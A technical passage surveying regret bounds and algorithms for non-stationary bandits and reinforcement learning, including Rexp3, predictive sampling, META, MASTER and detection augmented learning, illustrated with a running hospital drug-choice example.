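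They can achieve a bound that uses squared differences between averages of the comparator over neighbouring stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more rounds. A slow drift produces small differences between single rounds but larger ones between long stretches, so this measure does not treat it as negligible. In the worst case the bound matches the path-length rate up to logarithmic factors. It separates the comparator's movement from the size of the gradients, and the algorithm updates only about $\log T$ blocks of the long vector in each round.

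## A bandit whose rewards drift within a known limit

Gradient descent uses the slope of each round's loss, which shows the direction of a better decision. A learner that chooses between separate actions under bandit feedback doesn't get this information. Its problem is called a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) work out how much regret a learner cannot avoid when the payouts drift and the learner knows a limit on the total drift.

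### The model

The learner has $K$ actions. In every round, each action has a random reward between 0 and 1, and the learner sees only the reward of the action it took. (A reward of $r$ corresponds to a loss of $1-r$.) Here the variation budget $V_T$ limits the total movement of the mean rewards, again counting only the largest change in any action's mean in each round.

The comparator, called an oracle in this literature, takes the action with the highest mean reward in every round. It chooses by the means rather than the rewards that happen to come up, so ordinary luck doesn't count against the learner. If two drugs each cure a fixed share of patients, the oracle always chooses the one with the higher cure rate, even though the other would have cured some patients whom the chosen drug didn't cure.

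As a running example, suppose a hospital network chooses between two drugs 1,000 times a day for 1,000 days, and the cure rates can move by up to one percentage point a day. Then $K = 2$, $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $V_T = 10$.

### Improvements that nobody sees

Suppose the network has stopped prescribing an antibiotic because resistant bacteria cut its cure rate to 50%, and now uses another that cures 60% of patients. The records would show if the current drug got worse. But if resistance fades and the old drug's cure rate rises to 90%, they won't show it, because no patient receives the old drug. The network then loses an average of 0.3 cures per patient for as long as this continues.

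The only protection is to keep trying the drug that looks worse. Giving it to one patient in 100 loses an average of 0.001 cures per patient while it is worse. Once the drug recovers, the network might need ten trials to notice, which would take about 1,000 patients and lose about 300 cures. Giving it to one patient in ten cuts the delay to 100 patients and the loss to about 30 cures, but makes the loss while the drug is worse ten times as high. With full information, the network would need only ten patients and no experiments.

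### Restarting on a schedule

The learner also has to decide how long to rely on old rewards. An average over more rounds is less noisy, but more of its data may be out of date. Besbes and colleagues' algorithm, Rexp3, handles this by discarding all past rewards at fixed intervals.

Between restarts it runs Exp3, an older algorithm for bandits without a drift limit. Exp3 gives each action a weight $w_k$, starting at 1, and takes action $k$ with probability

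$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{K}.$$

The second term guarantees every action a minimum share of the rounds. When action $k$ pays a reward $X$, Exp3 multiplies its weight by $e^{\gamma X/(K p_k)}$. Dividing by $p_k$ makes up for rare trials. An action with a 1% chance of selection is credited with 100 times its reward when it is selected, so its credit equals its reward on average.

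To bound the regret, we divide the horizon into batches of $B$ rounds and restart Exp3 at the start of each. Within a batch, Exp3's regret against the best single action is of order $\sqrt{KB}$. Over all $T/B$ batches, this part of the regret adds up to order $T\sqrt{K}/\sqrt{B}$.

The oracle can also switch actions during a batch. Let $V_j$ be the total movement of the means in batch $j$, and suppose that in some round the batch's best single action trailed another by more than $2V_j$. Neither mean can move by more than $V_j$ within the batch, so the other action would have been ahead throughout. It would then have been the best single action, which is a contradiction. The gap is therefore never more than $2V_j$, and over the whole batch it costs at most $2V_jB$. The sum over all batches is at most $2V_TB$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total is

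$$\frac{T\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{B}} + V_T B.$$

Long batches reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal when $B = K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, and each is then $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

For the hospital network, this gives batches of about 2,700 rounds and a regret of about 54,000, or 0.054 a round. Minimising the sum exactly would shorten the batches to 1,700 rounds and reduce the regret only slightly, to 51,000. Without any drift, a single batch would have a regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, about 1,400.

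Over a batch of 2,700 rounds, the means can move by about 0.027 if the drift is steady. Each drug gets half of those rounds, and an estimate from that many has a typical error of about the same size. A longer batch would therefore add more error from outdated data than it removed from noise.

### What every learner must lose

Besbes and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better rate. Their hard case also uses batches. In each one, a random draw gives one action a mean of $1/2 + \varepsilon$, and the others have a mean of 1/2. In the running example, batches of 2,700 rounds with $\varepsilon = 0.027$ use up the budget of 10. Distinguishing a cure rate of 52.7% from one of 50% takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$, or about 1,400, trials. A large part of the batch is over by then, and the next draw makes the knowledge worthless. Any learner therefore has a worst-case regret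 of at least

$$\tfrac{1}{8}(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

which is about 3,400 here. The upper bound for Rexp3, with all its constants and logarithms, is about 111,000. The theory thus settles how regret grows with $T$ and $V_T$, but leaves a factor of more than 30 between what every learner can be made to lose and what Rexp3 can guarantee.

The hard case uses hundreds of changes, each too small to notice quickly. If the same budget were used for ten jumps from one extreme to the other, and a signal told the learner when to restart, the total regret over the 11 stretches would be at most about 4,700, again ignoring constants. Large jumps are easier to handle overall, but each can be worse for individual patients. A learner that misses a jump of size 1 may fail every patient until it reacts, while in the hard case no patient's chance of a cure falls by more than 2.7 percentage points.

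### The price of a schedule

Rexp3 restarts whether or not anything has changed. Suppose one drug works in all million rounds and the other in none. With Besbes and colleagues' settings for a budget of 10, Rexp3 restarts about every 2,400 rounds and has $\gamma \approx 0.018$. After each restart, the next patient has an even chance of getting the useless drug. The weight of the better drug then grows by about 0.9% per round on average, so Rexp3 makes roughly 96 wrong choices per batch, two-thirds of them in the first 250 rounds. Over the million rounds, that adds up to about 40,000 failed treatments.

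Setting the budget too low makes the batches too long. If the real drift is 80 but the schedule assumes 10, the second term of the bound rises to 217,000 and the total to 244,000. The right schedule, with batches of about 680 rounds, would give a total of 109,000.

Companies that set prices face the same choice. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity*, consider a seller who posts one price each period and sees only the resulting revenue. In their model, the budget limits how far the best price can move. When the seller doesn't know the budget, their method runs restart schedules for several possible budgets and gives more weight to those that earn more. The algorithm MASTER instead restarts only after detecting a change.

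Yang and colleagues also assume that today's price has no effect on tomorrow's demand. This assumption is false if customers learn to wait for discounts, just as the similar assumption in the drug example is false if heavy use of an antibiotic creates resistance.

### Sliding windows and discounting

A learner can also forget gradually. Many methods that do this build on upper confidence bounds (UCB). A UCB learner adds to each action's average reward a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of that average, then takes the action with the highest sum. A sliding-window version uses only the last $w$ rounds. A discounted version uses all rounds but multiplies each reward's weight by a factor slightly below 1 each round. With a factor of 0.99963, a reward from 2,700 rounds ago has 37% of its original weight.

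*Non-stationary Bandit Convex Optimization* (Liu, Baudry and colleagues, 2025) groups windows, discounting and scheduled restarts as passive ways of discarding old information, in contrast to methods that detect changes. The trade-off is much the same for all of them. With a window of $w$ rounds, noise in the averages adds about $\sqrt{K/w}$ regret per round, and each movement of the means distorts the averages for the next $w$ rounds. Total regret is again about $T\sqrt{K}/\sqrt{w} + V_T w$.

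The methods differ more in how they affect individuals. After a restart, the learner has no data at all, while a window always holds the latest $w$ rounds. Windows still force experiments, because if the learner hasn't tried an action for $w$ rounds, it has no average left for that action and must try it again. Discounting has the same effect more gradually, as the uncertainty about an untried action grows every round.

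The same paper extends the rate to continuous actions such as doses. For strongly convex losses, an efficient algorithm given the budget has regret of order $d^{2/3}V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $d$ is the number of quantities to set. For general convex losses, the best known algorithm's regret depends on $V_T$ and $T$ in the same way, but has a factor of $d^{5/3}$, and the algorithm requires too much computation to be practical.

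### Deployment without an end date

The regret of $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ is sublinear if the budget is fixed. In a deployment with no planned end, a fixed budget would mean that the world eventually almost stops changing. If it keeps drifting at a steady rate $v$ per round instead, then $V_T = vT$ and the bound becomes

$$2(KvT)^{1/3}T^{2/3} = 2(Kv)^{1/3}\,T.$$

The regret per round is then $2(Kv)^{1/3}$, however long the deployment lasts. The table shows what this means for the running example, without constants and logarithms.

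| Rounds | Regret per round, budget fixed at 10 | Regret per round, budget of 10 per million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| 8 million | 0.027 | 0.054 |
| 1 billion | 0.0054 | 0.054 |

The lower bound behaves the same way. At this rate of drift, there is an environment in which every learner loses at least 0.0034 per round on average, or about three cures a day in the hospital network. More experience doesn't reduce this minimum loss, because old records lose their value as fast as new ones arrive.

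Slower drift lowers the floor, but only in proportion to the cube root of the drift rate, so halving the floor requires drift that is eight times slower. Treating more patients per day has a similar effect because the world changes less from one patient to the next. If a network treats eight times as many patients with the same daily drift, the floor per patient halves, but the minimum number of lost cures per day quadruples.

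In simulations with two actions, Besbes and colleagues averaged Rexp3's regret over 20,000 runs for horizons of 3,000 to 40,000 rounds. With a fixed budget, regret grew as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When the budget grew as $\sqrt{T}$, regret grew as $T^{0.92}$, compared with a predicted $T^{0.83}$. When the budget grew as $T^{0.9}$, regret grew as $T^{1.00}$. Regret grew somewhat faster than predicted in all three cases, perhaps because the horizons were short.

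The floor is a worst case over all environments within the budget, where drift changes the ranking of the drugs in ways the learner can't predict. Other drift may cause less regret. For example, the same drug remains better if both cure rates fall together every winter, and the learner can anticipate changes that follow a known seasonal pattern.

### An oracle with information no learner can have

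Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023) argue in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* that regret against this oracle can be a misleading score. In their main example, a steady action always succeeds with probability 0.8. Before every round, a fair coin sets the success probability of a second, changing action to either 0 or 1. The oracle takes the changing action when the coin sets it to 1 and the steady one otherwise, so it earns $0.9T$ on average. No learner can predict the coin, so for a learner the changing action's expected reward is 0.5. The best learner therefore always takes the steady action, earns $0.8T$ on average and has a dynamic regret of $0.1T$.

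This is consistent with Besbes and colleagues' theorem. The changing action's mean jumps by 1 in about half of all rounds, so the budget is about $T/2$, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee sublinear regret. As in the earlier fair-coin example, the regret comes from the oracle's extra information.

The same rewards can also be described by saying that the changing action succeeds with probability 0.5 in every round. Under this description nothing changes, the oracle earns $0.8T$, and the best learner's regret is zero. No data could show which description is right, because the rewards a learner sees have the same distribution under both.

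Liu, Kuang and Van Roy therefore call a bandit stationary if, for every sequence of actions, the probabilities of the resulting rewards don't depend on the rounds in which the learner takes those actions. Otherwise, the environment is changing. This definition doesn't refer to means, and their example is stationary under it.

The oracle is a better benchmark when the coin is tossed less often. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of a new toss. A learner can try the changing action, stay with it until it fails, and wait 40 rounds before trying it again. This strategy earns about 0.88 per round, close to the oracle's 0.9.

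| New coin toss | Oracle | Best single action in the long run | Achievable by a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 round in 100 on average | 0.9 | 0.8 | at least 0.88 |
| Almost never | 0.9 | 0.8 | close to 0.9 |

The best single action is an accurate benchmark when the coin is tossed every round, but when tosses are rare, a good learner beats it by almost $0.1T$.

### Predictive sampling

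Confusing the current state with lasting knowledge can also affect how an algorithm explores. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit algorithm, keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate. In every round it draws one rate from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. This makes it more likely to try actions whose success rates are uncertain, which makes sense if what it learns will stay true.

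*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) shows how Thompson sampling can fail, using a choice between two coins that each pay a dollar for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second is equally likely to be a coin that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and after each round it has a 99% chance of being replaced by a new coin of the same kind. Thompson sampling chooses the second coin in at least 49.5% of rounds and earns at most 75 cents a round on average, while always choosing the first would earn 99 cents. If there are many coins of the second kind and only 1% of them land heads, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents a round.

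Their alternative, predictive sampling, changes what the algorithm draws. In every round it

1. draws a complete sequence of future rewards that is plausible given the history,
2. calculates the expected reward of each action in the current round as if that future were certain,
3. takes the action with the highest expected reward.

If an action changes quickly, its future rewards provide little information about its current reward. The calculated value of the coin that is almost always swapped stays between 0.245 and 0.755 whatever future the algorithm draws, so predictive sampling never chooses it over the 99% coin. If a coin rarely changes, drawing a future full of heads makes heads likely now, so the algorithm will sometimes try it. In a stationary bandit, predictive sampling acts exactly like Thompson sampling.

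The difference has a simple formula when each action's mean reward follows $\theta_{t+1} = \gamma\theta_t + \text{noise}$, where a $\gamma$ near 1 means slow change. Both algorithms then draw an action's value from normal distributions with the same centre. If Thompson sampling's distribution has variance $s^2$, predictive sampling's has variance

$$\frac{\gamma^2 s^4}{\gamma^2 s^2 + x},$$

where the positive number $x$ depends on $\gamma$ and the amount of noise. For an untried action, with both the long-run variance of $\theta$ and the variance of the reward noise equal to 1, predictive sampling has 56% of Thompson sampling's variance at $\gamma = 0.9$, and only 0.5% at $\gamma = 0.1$. It therefore explores far less when the information would soon be useless.

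Predictive sampling collected more reward than Thompson sampling in all 15 such two-action environments, each simulated over 1,000 rounds. It also beat Rexp3, discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB in similar environments with rewards cut off at 0 and 1. However, the comparison favours predictive sampling, because Liu, Kuang and Van Roy gave it the exact parameters of the drift but gave Rexp3 only the variation budget.

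They also replace the oracle. One of their benchmarks chooses the action with the highest expected reward given the past rewards of all actions, including those the learner didn't take. In the example with the steady and the changing action, this benchmark earns $0.8T$, so the best learner has zero regret. Their proofs use a related benchmark that uses future rewards instead. They show that in some environments every learner still has regret proportional to $T$ against this benchmark.

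### How far the objection goes

A bound against the oracle needs no prior, meaning no assumption about how likely different kinds of change are. Besbes and colleagues' bound holds for every sequence of means within the budget, and for every valid description of the same environment at once. In the coin-toss example, one can apply it to the description in which the changing action always has a mean of 0.5. The means then don't vary, so Rexp3 with a suitably small budget has sublinear regret against $0.8T$.

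Predictive sampling depends on a correct model of how rewards change, and bandit feedback can fail to reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose the designer assumes that the coin decides every round, but the changing action has in fact settled at a success probability of 1. Predictive sampling values that action at 0.5, so it never tries it, loses 0.2 per round indefinitely and never receives a reward that could correct the assumption. Rexp3 would eventually find the better action, because it gives every action a minimum share of the rounds. A hospital therefore has to choose between running experiments that may be pointless and relying on a model whose errors may never show up in its own records.

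A different reply keeps the oracle but counts fewer changes. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, argue that a learner needs to start afresh only when every action has become costly to keep. Write $\delta_t(a)$ for the gap between the best mean in round $t$ and the mean of action $a$. An action becomes unsafe if, on some interval from round $s_1$ to round $s_2$,

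$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2} \delta_t(a) \ge \sqrt{K(s_2 - s_1)}.$$

A significant shift occurs once every action has become unsafe since the previous shift. In the earlier case where both losses jumped up and down together, the total variation was 499.5 over 1,000 rounds, but there is no significant shift because the same action is always best. Brief reversals don't count either. If the better of two drugs falls ten percentage points behind the other, the reversal must last about 200 patients before it can make that drug unsafe. Leaving out such brief reversals keeps the regret bound low, but up to 20 more patients may go uncured during one.

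Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, needs neither a budget nor the number of shifts. It drops actions that appear unsafe, tries dropped actions again at random times, and restarts when none are left. With $\tilde{L}$ significant shifts, its regret is of order $\sqrt{(\tilde{L}+1)KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, and it also matches the $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ rate. The main theorem multiplies the bound by $\log^3 T$, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds, so even without any shift the bound exceeds the largest possible regret. A refined version reduces the factor to about 38 for two actions, not counting a further constant. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) extends the idea to problems with infinitely many actions.

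Counting only significant shifts excludes changes that don't matter, but the bound is still proportional to $T$ in Liu, Kuang and Van Roy's example. The steady action there earns 0.1 less per round than the oracle on average, so it becomes unsafe within about 200 rounds, and the changing action becomes unsafe much sooner. A significant shift therefore occurs at least every 200 rounds or so.

META's guarantee also covers only total regret. Suk and Kpotufe point out that it may not keep regret near $\sqrt{K \times \text{length}}$ in every phase between two shifts. Quick reactions in some phases can offset a slow one in another, even though the phases may affect different patients.

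## MASTER, an algorithm that must detect change by itself

Rexp3 needs a drift budget in advance. META doesn't, but it only chooses between separate actions. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) introduces MASTER, an algorithm for a much wider range of problems, including those where a decision affects what happens next. MASTER wraps around an existing learner and must detect by itself when what that learner has learned is out of date.

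### When decisions affect later states

In reinforcement learning, each action affects both the learner's immediate reward and the state it reaches next. For example, a doctor treating a patient over ten weeks might give a strong drug that helps in week 1 but leaves the patient too weak for surgery in week 5. The learner therefore looks for a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. In the episodic version, each round is a whole episode, such as one patient's ten weeks, and regret compares the learner's expected reward in the episode with that of the best policy at the time. Regret includes lasting harm within an episode, since the best policy would have avoided the weakened state. It doesn't include harm that carries over from one episode to the next, because the formula takes each episode's starting state as given.

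Wei and Luo point out that most earlier methods for changing environments required knowing in advance how much, or how many times, the environment would change. This information is rarely available. A hospital, for example, can count last year's changes, but it doesn't know when the next resistant strain will arrive.

Auer, Gajane and Ortner had already removed this requirement for bandits in 2019. Their algorithm, AdSwitch, has regret of order $\sqrt{LT}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the number of stretches without change. It achieves this bound by controlling how often the learner tries each action. Wei and Luo explain that this method doesn't suit most reinforcement learning algorithms, which follow the policy with the highest optimistic estimate.

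### Copies on several time scales

MASTER needs a base learner that works well when nothing changes. In every round $t$, the base learner must also produce an optimistic estimate $\tilde{f}_t$ of the best expected reward available. UCB learners already do this when they add a bonus to each average. If the best expected reward is $f^*$ and the learner receives rewards $R_t$, then in a stationary environment two conditions must hold with high probability:

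$$\tilde{f}_t \ge f^* \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{s=1}^{t} \tilde{f}_s \;\le\; t\,\rho(t) + \sum_{s=1}^{t} R_s.$$

The first condition makes the estimate optimistic, and the second keeps it from being much too optimistic. The quantity $\rho(t)$ is essentially the learner's average regret and is at least $1/\sqrt{t}$. Under slight drift, the conditions can each be violated, but by no more than the drift so far.

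A base learner can miss improvements, as the hospital did when its old antibiotic became effective again. MASTER therefore keeps starting new copies of the base learner. It works in blocks of $2^n$ rounds and, for each $m$ from 0 to $n$, divides the block into intervals of length $2^m$. In each interval of length $2^m$, it schedules a copy with probability $\rho(2^n)/\rho(2^m)$. The table shows some of the lengths for a block of 1,024 rounds and $\rho(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$.

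| Length of copy | Intervals of this length | Chance of a copy in each | Copies on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 256 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 64 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 16 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 |
| 4 | 256 | 1/16 | 16 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 |

In every round, MASTER follows the shortest copy scheduled for that round and updates only that copy, while the others pause and keep their data. Short copies can reveal large changes quickly, but small changes require longer copies because it takes more data to tell them from noise. With these probabilities, the copy that spans the whole block is active in only about 4% of rounds, so most decisions come from copies with less data.

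### Two tests for change

In the antibiotic example, the drug in use cures 60% of patients, while the abandoned drug's cure rate has risen back to 90%. The long-running copy has stopped trying the abandoned drug, and its optimistic estimate is only slightly above 0.6. A fresh copy tries both drugs, soon chooses mostly the better one, and finishes with an average reward of nearly 0.9. If nothing had changed, an average reward could not be so far above an optimistic estimate. When a copy finishes, MASTER's first test checks for this contradiction by comparing the copy's average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began.

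The second test checks for the opposite contradiction, where rewards fall short of the estimates, as happens when the drug in use gets worse. To detect this, MASTER checks the average shortfall since the start of the block.

When either test exceeds its threshold, MASTER discards all the copies and restarts with a block of one round. If a block ends without an alarm, the next block is twice as long and also starts with fresh copies.

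### The claimed bound

Let $\Delta$ be the total change, which for a bandit corresponds to the variation budget $V_T$. Leaving out logarithms and factors such as the number of actions, Wei and Luo's bound is

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{LT},\; \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\}.$$

The first term is the regret a learner would achieve if told when to restart. Each of the $L$ stretches lasts $T/L$ rounds on average and adds regret of about $\sqrt{T/L}$, for a total of $\sqrt{LT}$. The second term covers gradual drift, where every round may count as a change and $\sqrt{LT}$ would be useless. No algorithm can improve on these rates, even if it knows $L$ and $\Delta$.

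In the hospital network, with a million rounds and a total change of 10, the second term is about 22,500. If the change comes as ten large jumps, $L = 11$ and the first term is only about 3,300. A learner that restarts every $B$ rounds can't match this, because after each jump it may do badly until the next restart. Its regret is of order $LB + T/\sqrt{B}$, which is of order $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or about 22,200, even with the best $B$. According to Wei and Luo, earlier methods that used fixed schedules, windows or discounting did no better than this on problems more complex than simple bandits, even if they knew $L$.

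The bound applies to several kinds of bandit and to episodic reinforcement learning. If the process never restarts, MASTER needs extra information, such as a limit on how long it takes to move between states. Without this information, Wei and Luo's method has additional regret of order $T^{3/4}$, which is about 32,000 over a million rounds.

### Thresholds that no data can reach

The bound leaves out constants and logarithms, and these turn out to be enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put them back. For a copy of length $2^m$, the first test requires a difference of at least

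$$54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln(T/\delta)\,\rho(2^m),$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The 54 is the product of a 6 from the guarantee for many copies and a 9 from the test. The factor $\log_2 T + 1$ is the number of time scales, and $\ln(T/\delta)$ makes false alarms unlikely over the whole horizon.

Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 1. Over a million rounds, however, the threshold is at least 15.6, even for the longest possible copy and the smallest $\rho$ that Wei and Luo allow. It falls to 1 only when

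$$\sqrt{T} \ge 54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\ln T,$$

which first happens at about 1.24 billion rounds. At 1,000 patients a day, that would take over 3,400 years.

The minimum of 1.24 billion rounds strictly applies only to the first test, although Gerogiannis and colleagues give it for the whole detection mechanism. The second test has a constant of 18 instead of 54, so the same calculation gives a minimum of about 80 million rounds, or 220 years of patients. Both figures assume the largest possible difference. If the difference can only reach 0.1, the first test needs at least 313 billion rounds. For a two-armed bandit with the function $\rho$ that Wei and Luo actually propose, Gerogiannis and colleagues put the minimum at 143 billion.

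The regret bound has the same problem. With its constants, and even if nothing ever changes, it is at least

$$24\,(\log_2 T + 1)\ln T\,\sqrt{T}\,(1 + 15\ln T).$$

For a million rounds the bound is about 1.4 billion, but a learner that fails every patient has a regret of only one million. The bound stays above the regret of total failure until about $4 \times 10^{14}$ rounds, so it gives no useful guarantee over shorter horizons. MASTER may still perform well there, since an algorithm can do much better than its bound, but without working tests it only keeps starting new copies at random.

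### What happened in simulation

Gerogiannis and colleagues simulated a bandit with five actions over horizons of up to 100,000 rounds, with 4,000 runs each. In an easier problem, each change moved the mean rewards of randomly chosen actions by 0.1 to 0.4. In a harder one, the worst action became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. They compared MASTER with several methods, including GLR-klUCB (Besson and colleagues, 2022), which applies a statistical change detector to the rewards of each action. The table shows the average number of changes that MASTER and GLR-klUCB declared over 100,000 rounds.

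| Actual changes | MASTER, both problems | GLR-klUCB, easier problem | GLR-klUCB, harder problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3 | 1.2 |
| 101 | 0 | 69.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 136.9 | 83.8 |

MASTER's zeros were inevitable because 100,000 rounds is far below the minimum for either test, so the regret results are more informative. In the easier problem, MASTER's regret was close to that of a learner that restarts with 5% probability each round, and the methods with change detectors did much better. In the harder problem, every other method beat MASTER, although the random restarts did so only when changes were frequent.

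Lower thresholds might let MASTER detect real changes, but Wei and Luo's proof would no longer cover the algorithm. GLR-klUCB also detected few of the small changes in the harder problem. Missing such a change adds little regret per round, because the new best action is better by at most 0.05.

### A dispute about the proof

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report a more basic error in the proof of MASTER's bound. The proof has to show that a copy of the right length will start soon enough after a change to reveal it. Wei and Luo assume that the block is still running, but they use the probability of scheduling such a copy without that assumption. Scheduled copies can trigger a restart that ends the block, so the assumption can change the probability. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that the proof can be easily repaired and believe that the error could invalidate the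 bound.

The objection may be less serious than it sounds. Whether a block survives until a given round depends only on earlier rounds, and MASTER schedules each copy independently, so the block's survival should not affect the chance that a new copy starts in that round. A proof that takes the copies in chronological order might therefore avoid the difficulty. Until someone settles this point, MASTER's bound is best treated as disputed.

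### Looking for changes in the data

MASTER detects change indirectly, by checking whether the base learner's guarantee has failed. In *DAL*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose testing the rewards directly. Their method, detection augmented learning, combines any learner designed for a stationary environment with a change detector and a schedule of forced trials, called probes. When the detector finds a change, the method clears all data and restarts the learner.

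One of their detectors is the generalised likelihood ratio test. It takes all the rewards from one action, splits them at every possible point and measures how much better two separate averages fit than a single one. For $n$ rewards with overall average $\hat{\mu}$, and averages $\hat{\mu}_1$ and $\hat{\mu}_2$ before and after a split at $k$, the statistic is

$$k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{\mu}_1, \hat{\mu}) + (n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat{\mu}_2, \hat{\mu}),$$

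where $\mathrm{kl}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how different two success rates are. The experiments use a threshold of $\ln(n^{3/2}\sqrt{T})$.

Suppose a drug cures 30 of 60 patients and then, after a change, 54 of the next 60. The detector's statistic is 12.2, below the threshold of 14.1 for a million rounds, so it raises no alarm. If the drug instead cures 40 of 80 and then 72 of 80, the statistic is 16.3 and the threshold is 14.5, so 160 patients are enough to detect the change. The larger sample helps because the statistic grows in proportion to the number of patients, while the threshold grows only logarithmically. MASTER's first test could not detect this change at the same horizon, because it would need a difference of at least 15.6 between two numbers that never exceed 1.

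The probes cover actions that the learner would otherwise rarely try. After each restart, the method tries every action on a chosen list once, then lets the learner choose actions for a long time before going through the list again. The list can be much shorter than the full set. If 100 treatments differ in ten measured features and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features, ten suitably chosen treatments will reveal any change in the weights.

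### The conditions for its guarantee

The expanded version of the work, *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026), proves a regret of order $\sqrt{LT}$ for many kinds of bandit, leaving out logarithms and other factors. The guarantee applies only if the environment changes in jumps, each jump noticeably changes the average reward of at least one action on the list, and the jumps are far enough apart for the detector to collect data before and after each one. The user doesn't have to know the size or timing of the jumps.

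"Far enough apart" is a severe condition. With $N$ actions on the list, and no patient characteristics to take into account, the theorem's schedule goes through the list once every

$$2\sqrt{\frac{NT}{k}}\,\ln^2 T$$

rounds, where $k$ is 1 before the first restart, 2 before the second and so on. For the hospital network's two drugs and a million rounds, this means one probe of each drug every 540,000 rounds. Over a billion rounds, each drug would get about 26 probes before the first restart. Even if a drug went from curing nobody to curing everybody, the statistic from 26 probes would be at most $26 \ln 2 \approx 18$, while the theorem requires a threshold above $\ln T \approx 20.7$. In this example, then, the guarantee for detection augmented learning is also of no use at a billion rounds, for much the same reason as MASTER's.

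The algorithm works in practice because the experiments use a variant that the theorem doesn't cover. When the number of actions is finite, the variant's detector also uses the rewards from the learner's own choices. Most of the detections in the 50,000-round experiments with ten actions must come from this variant, because the formula gives an initial gap of about 166,000 rounds between cycles. Detection is therefore likely to be weakest for actions that the learner has abandoned, such as the old antibiotic.

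### How well it works

Gerogiannis and colleagues tested the method on nine kinds of bandit over 50,000 rounds, with 15 runs each. The number of changes averaged about 9, 76 or 660. They report lower regret than all the competing methods, including some that received information about the changes in advance. The advantage narrowed when changes were frequent, because the detector missed more of them. The simulations did not enforce the required spacing between changes.

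The researchers also tested the method on nine real datasets, including processor settings, share prices and advertising clicks, and its results were the best or close to the best. One dataset came from trials of COVID-19 treatments, with 13 classes of treatment and about 74,000 rounds. They built these rounds by expanding monthly counts of outcomes, so the algorithm never chose a treatment for a real patient.

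In a separate experiment, the detector used only the probes, presumably more of them than the theorem prescribes. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared a fixed order of probes with a rule that favours actions whose rewards already show signs of change.

| Rounds | Average number of changes | Order of probes | Changes found | Average delay of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 9.3 | fixed | 5.1 | 1,624 rounds |
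| 50,000 | 9.3 | adaptive | 6.3 | 1,030 rounds |
| 1,000,000 | 15.7 | fixed | 13.1 | 7,482 rounds |
| 1,000,000 | 15.7 | adaptive | 13.9 | 3,288 rounds |

The adaptive rule reduced regret by 13% over a million rounds but made almost no difference over 50,000, where regret was 3,083 compared with 3,055 for the fixed order. In the shorter experiment, it still detected more changes and did so about 600 rounds sooner. Total regret hardly reflects this difference, which could matter a great deal to patients treated just after a change. Even with the adaptive rule, a clinic with ten patients a day would miss about a third of the changes and take more than three months on average to detect the others.

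Gradual drift has no clear moment of change to detect, and the $\sqrt{LT}$ theorem doesn't apply to it. In one experiment, the parameters took a small random step every round, and WeightUCB, which gives old data less weight, was given the true amount of drift. For the smallest steps, WeightUCB had 7.3 times the regret of detection augmented learning in one kind of bandit and 3.4 times in another. Once the steps were large enough, WeightUCB did better in two of the three kinds tested.

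### Probing a whole course of treatment

In reinforcement learning, a change can affect the rewards or the chances of moving from one state to another. DARLING extends detection augmented learning to this setting by adding probing episodes, in which it chooses every action at random. With 100 states, five actions and ten steps per episode, it must monitor 5,000 series of rewards and 500,000 series of transitions.

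Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that, with $S$ states, $A$ actions, $H$ steps and $N$ changes over $T$ episodes, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$. For the numbers above, with ten changes and a million episodes, this lower bound is about 2.2 million, ignoring constants. The corresponding rate for MASTER has $H^5$ in place of $H^3$, which gives 22 million, more than the largest possible regret of 10 million. DARLING matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, provided that changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state at every step with at least some fixed probability.

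This second condition is hard to meet in a long course of treatment. If a patient reaches a certain state only after one particular sequence of nine treatments, each chosen from five options, random choices will produce that sequence about once in two million probing episodes. A change in how to treat patients in that state would go unnoticed. Each probing episode also gives a patient ten weeks of randomly chosen treatment, which safety limits would often forbid.

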